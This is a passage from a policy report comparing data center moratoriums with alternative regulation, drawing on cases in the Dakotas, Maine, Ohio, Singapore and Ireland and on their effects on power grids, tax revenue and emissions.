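South Dakota rejected a moratorium and passed a "Data Center Bill of Rights" instead. Mayo reports that the law requires large data centers to cover their own costs and lets local governments regulate or block them. Mayo also compares two towns in North Dakota. In Williston, a company built 800 feet from homes and overwhelmed the local grid, and the county commission eventually voted to cut off its power. In Ellendale, another company chose a remote site and bought surplus wind power, which lowered local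 electricity costs by $5 million in one year. A blanket halt would have stopped both projects. But a rule on distance and grid capacity would have served Williston's residents better than a vote after the harm had occurred.

Legislators can also end tax breaks without stopping construction, as Maine did after its governor vetoed the moratorium. Developers who depended on the breaks might go elsewhere, but those who came anyway would pay more tax. Voluntary payments from the industry have been much smaller than the revenue at stake. In Ohio, five data center companies gave $8.4 million to help people pay their electricity bills. Shillcock (2026) calculates in *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit* that the money would reach only about 21,000 people, which works out to roughly $400 each.

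### What happened in Singapore and Dublin

Singapore, which has little land, stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when data centers were using around 7 percent of its electricity. It lifted the pause in January 2022. The government then replaced an open market with rationing, asking companies to compete for a limited amount of new capacity. In July 2023, after developers had waited about four years, it awarded the first new capacity, about 80 MW, to four bidders that met its efficiency and other standards. In 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 MW more.

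Much of the industry's growth went across the border to Johor, in Malaysia. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 MW of data center capacity there in 2021 and more than 1,300 MW in 2024, including sites that developers were still planning or building. Johor also had cheap land and power, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. Malaysia gets more than two-fifths of its electricity from coal, while Singapore relies almost entirely on gas, so any project that crossed the border probably caused more emissions than it would have in Singapore.

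After Ireland's energy regulator tightened its rules in November 2021, the grid operator effectively stopped offering connections to new data centers in the Dublin area. Companies that already had contracts kept expanding, and data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. The pause did not reduce demand, though it probably slowed its growth. The American moratorium bill would prevent expansion like Dublin's by stopping half-built sites and upgrades, at a much higher cost to their owners.

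The Irish regulator published a permanent policy in December 2025. New data centers must provide enough generation or storage to match the power they request, and must eventually cover at least 80 percent of their annual use with new renewable electricity generated in Ireland. These rules address both supply and emissions, which Ohio's tariff does not. American states could adopt a similar requirement without a pause, but Ireland took four years to write its policy, and American developers could build many data centers in that time.
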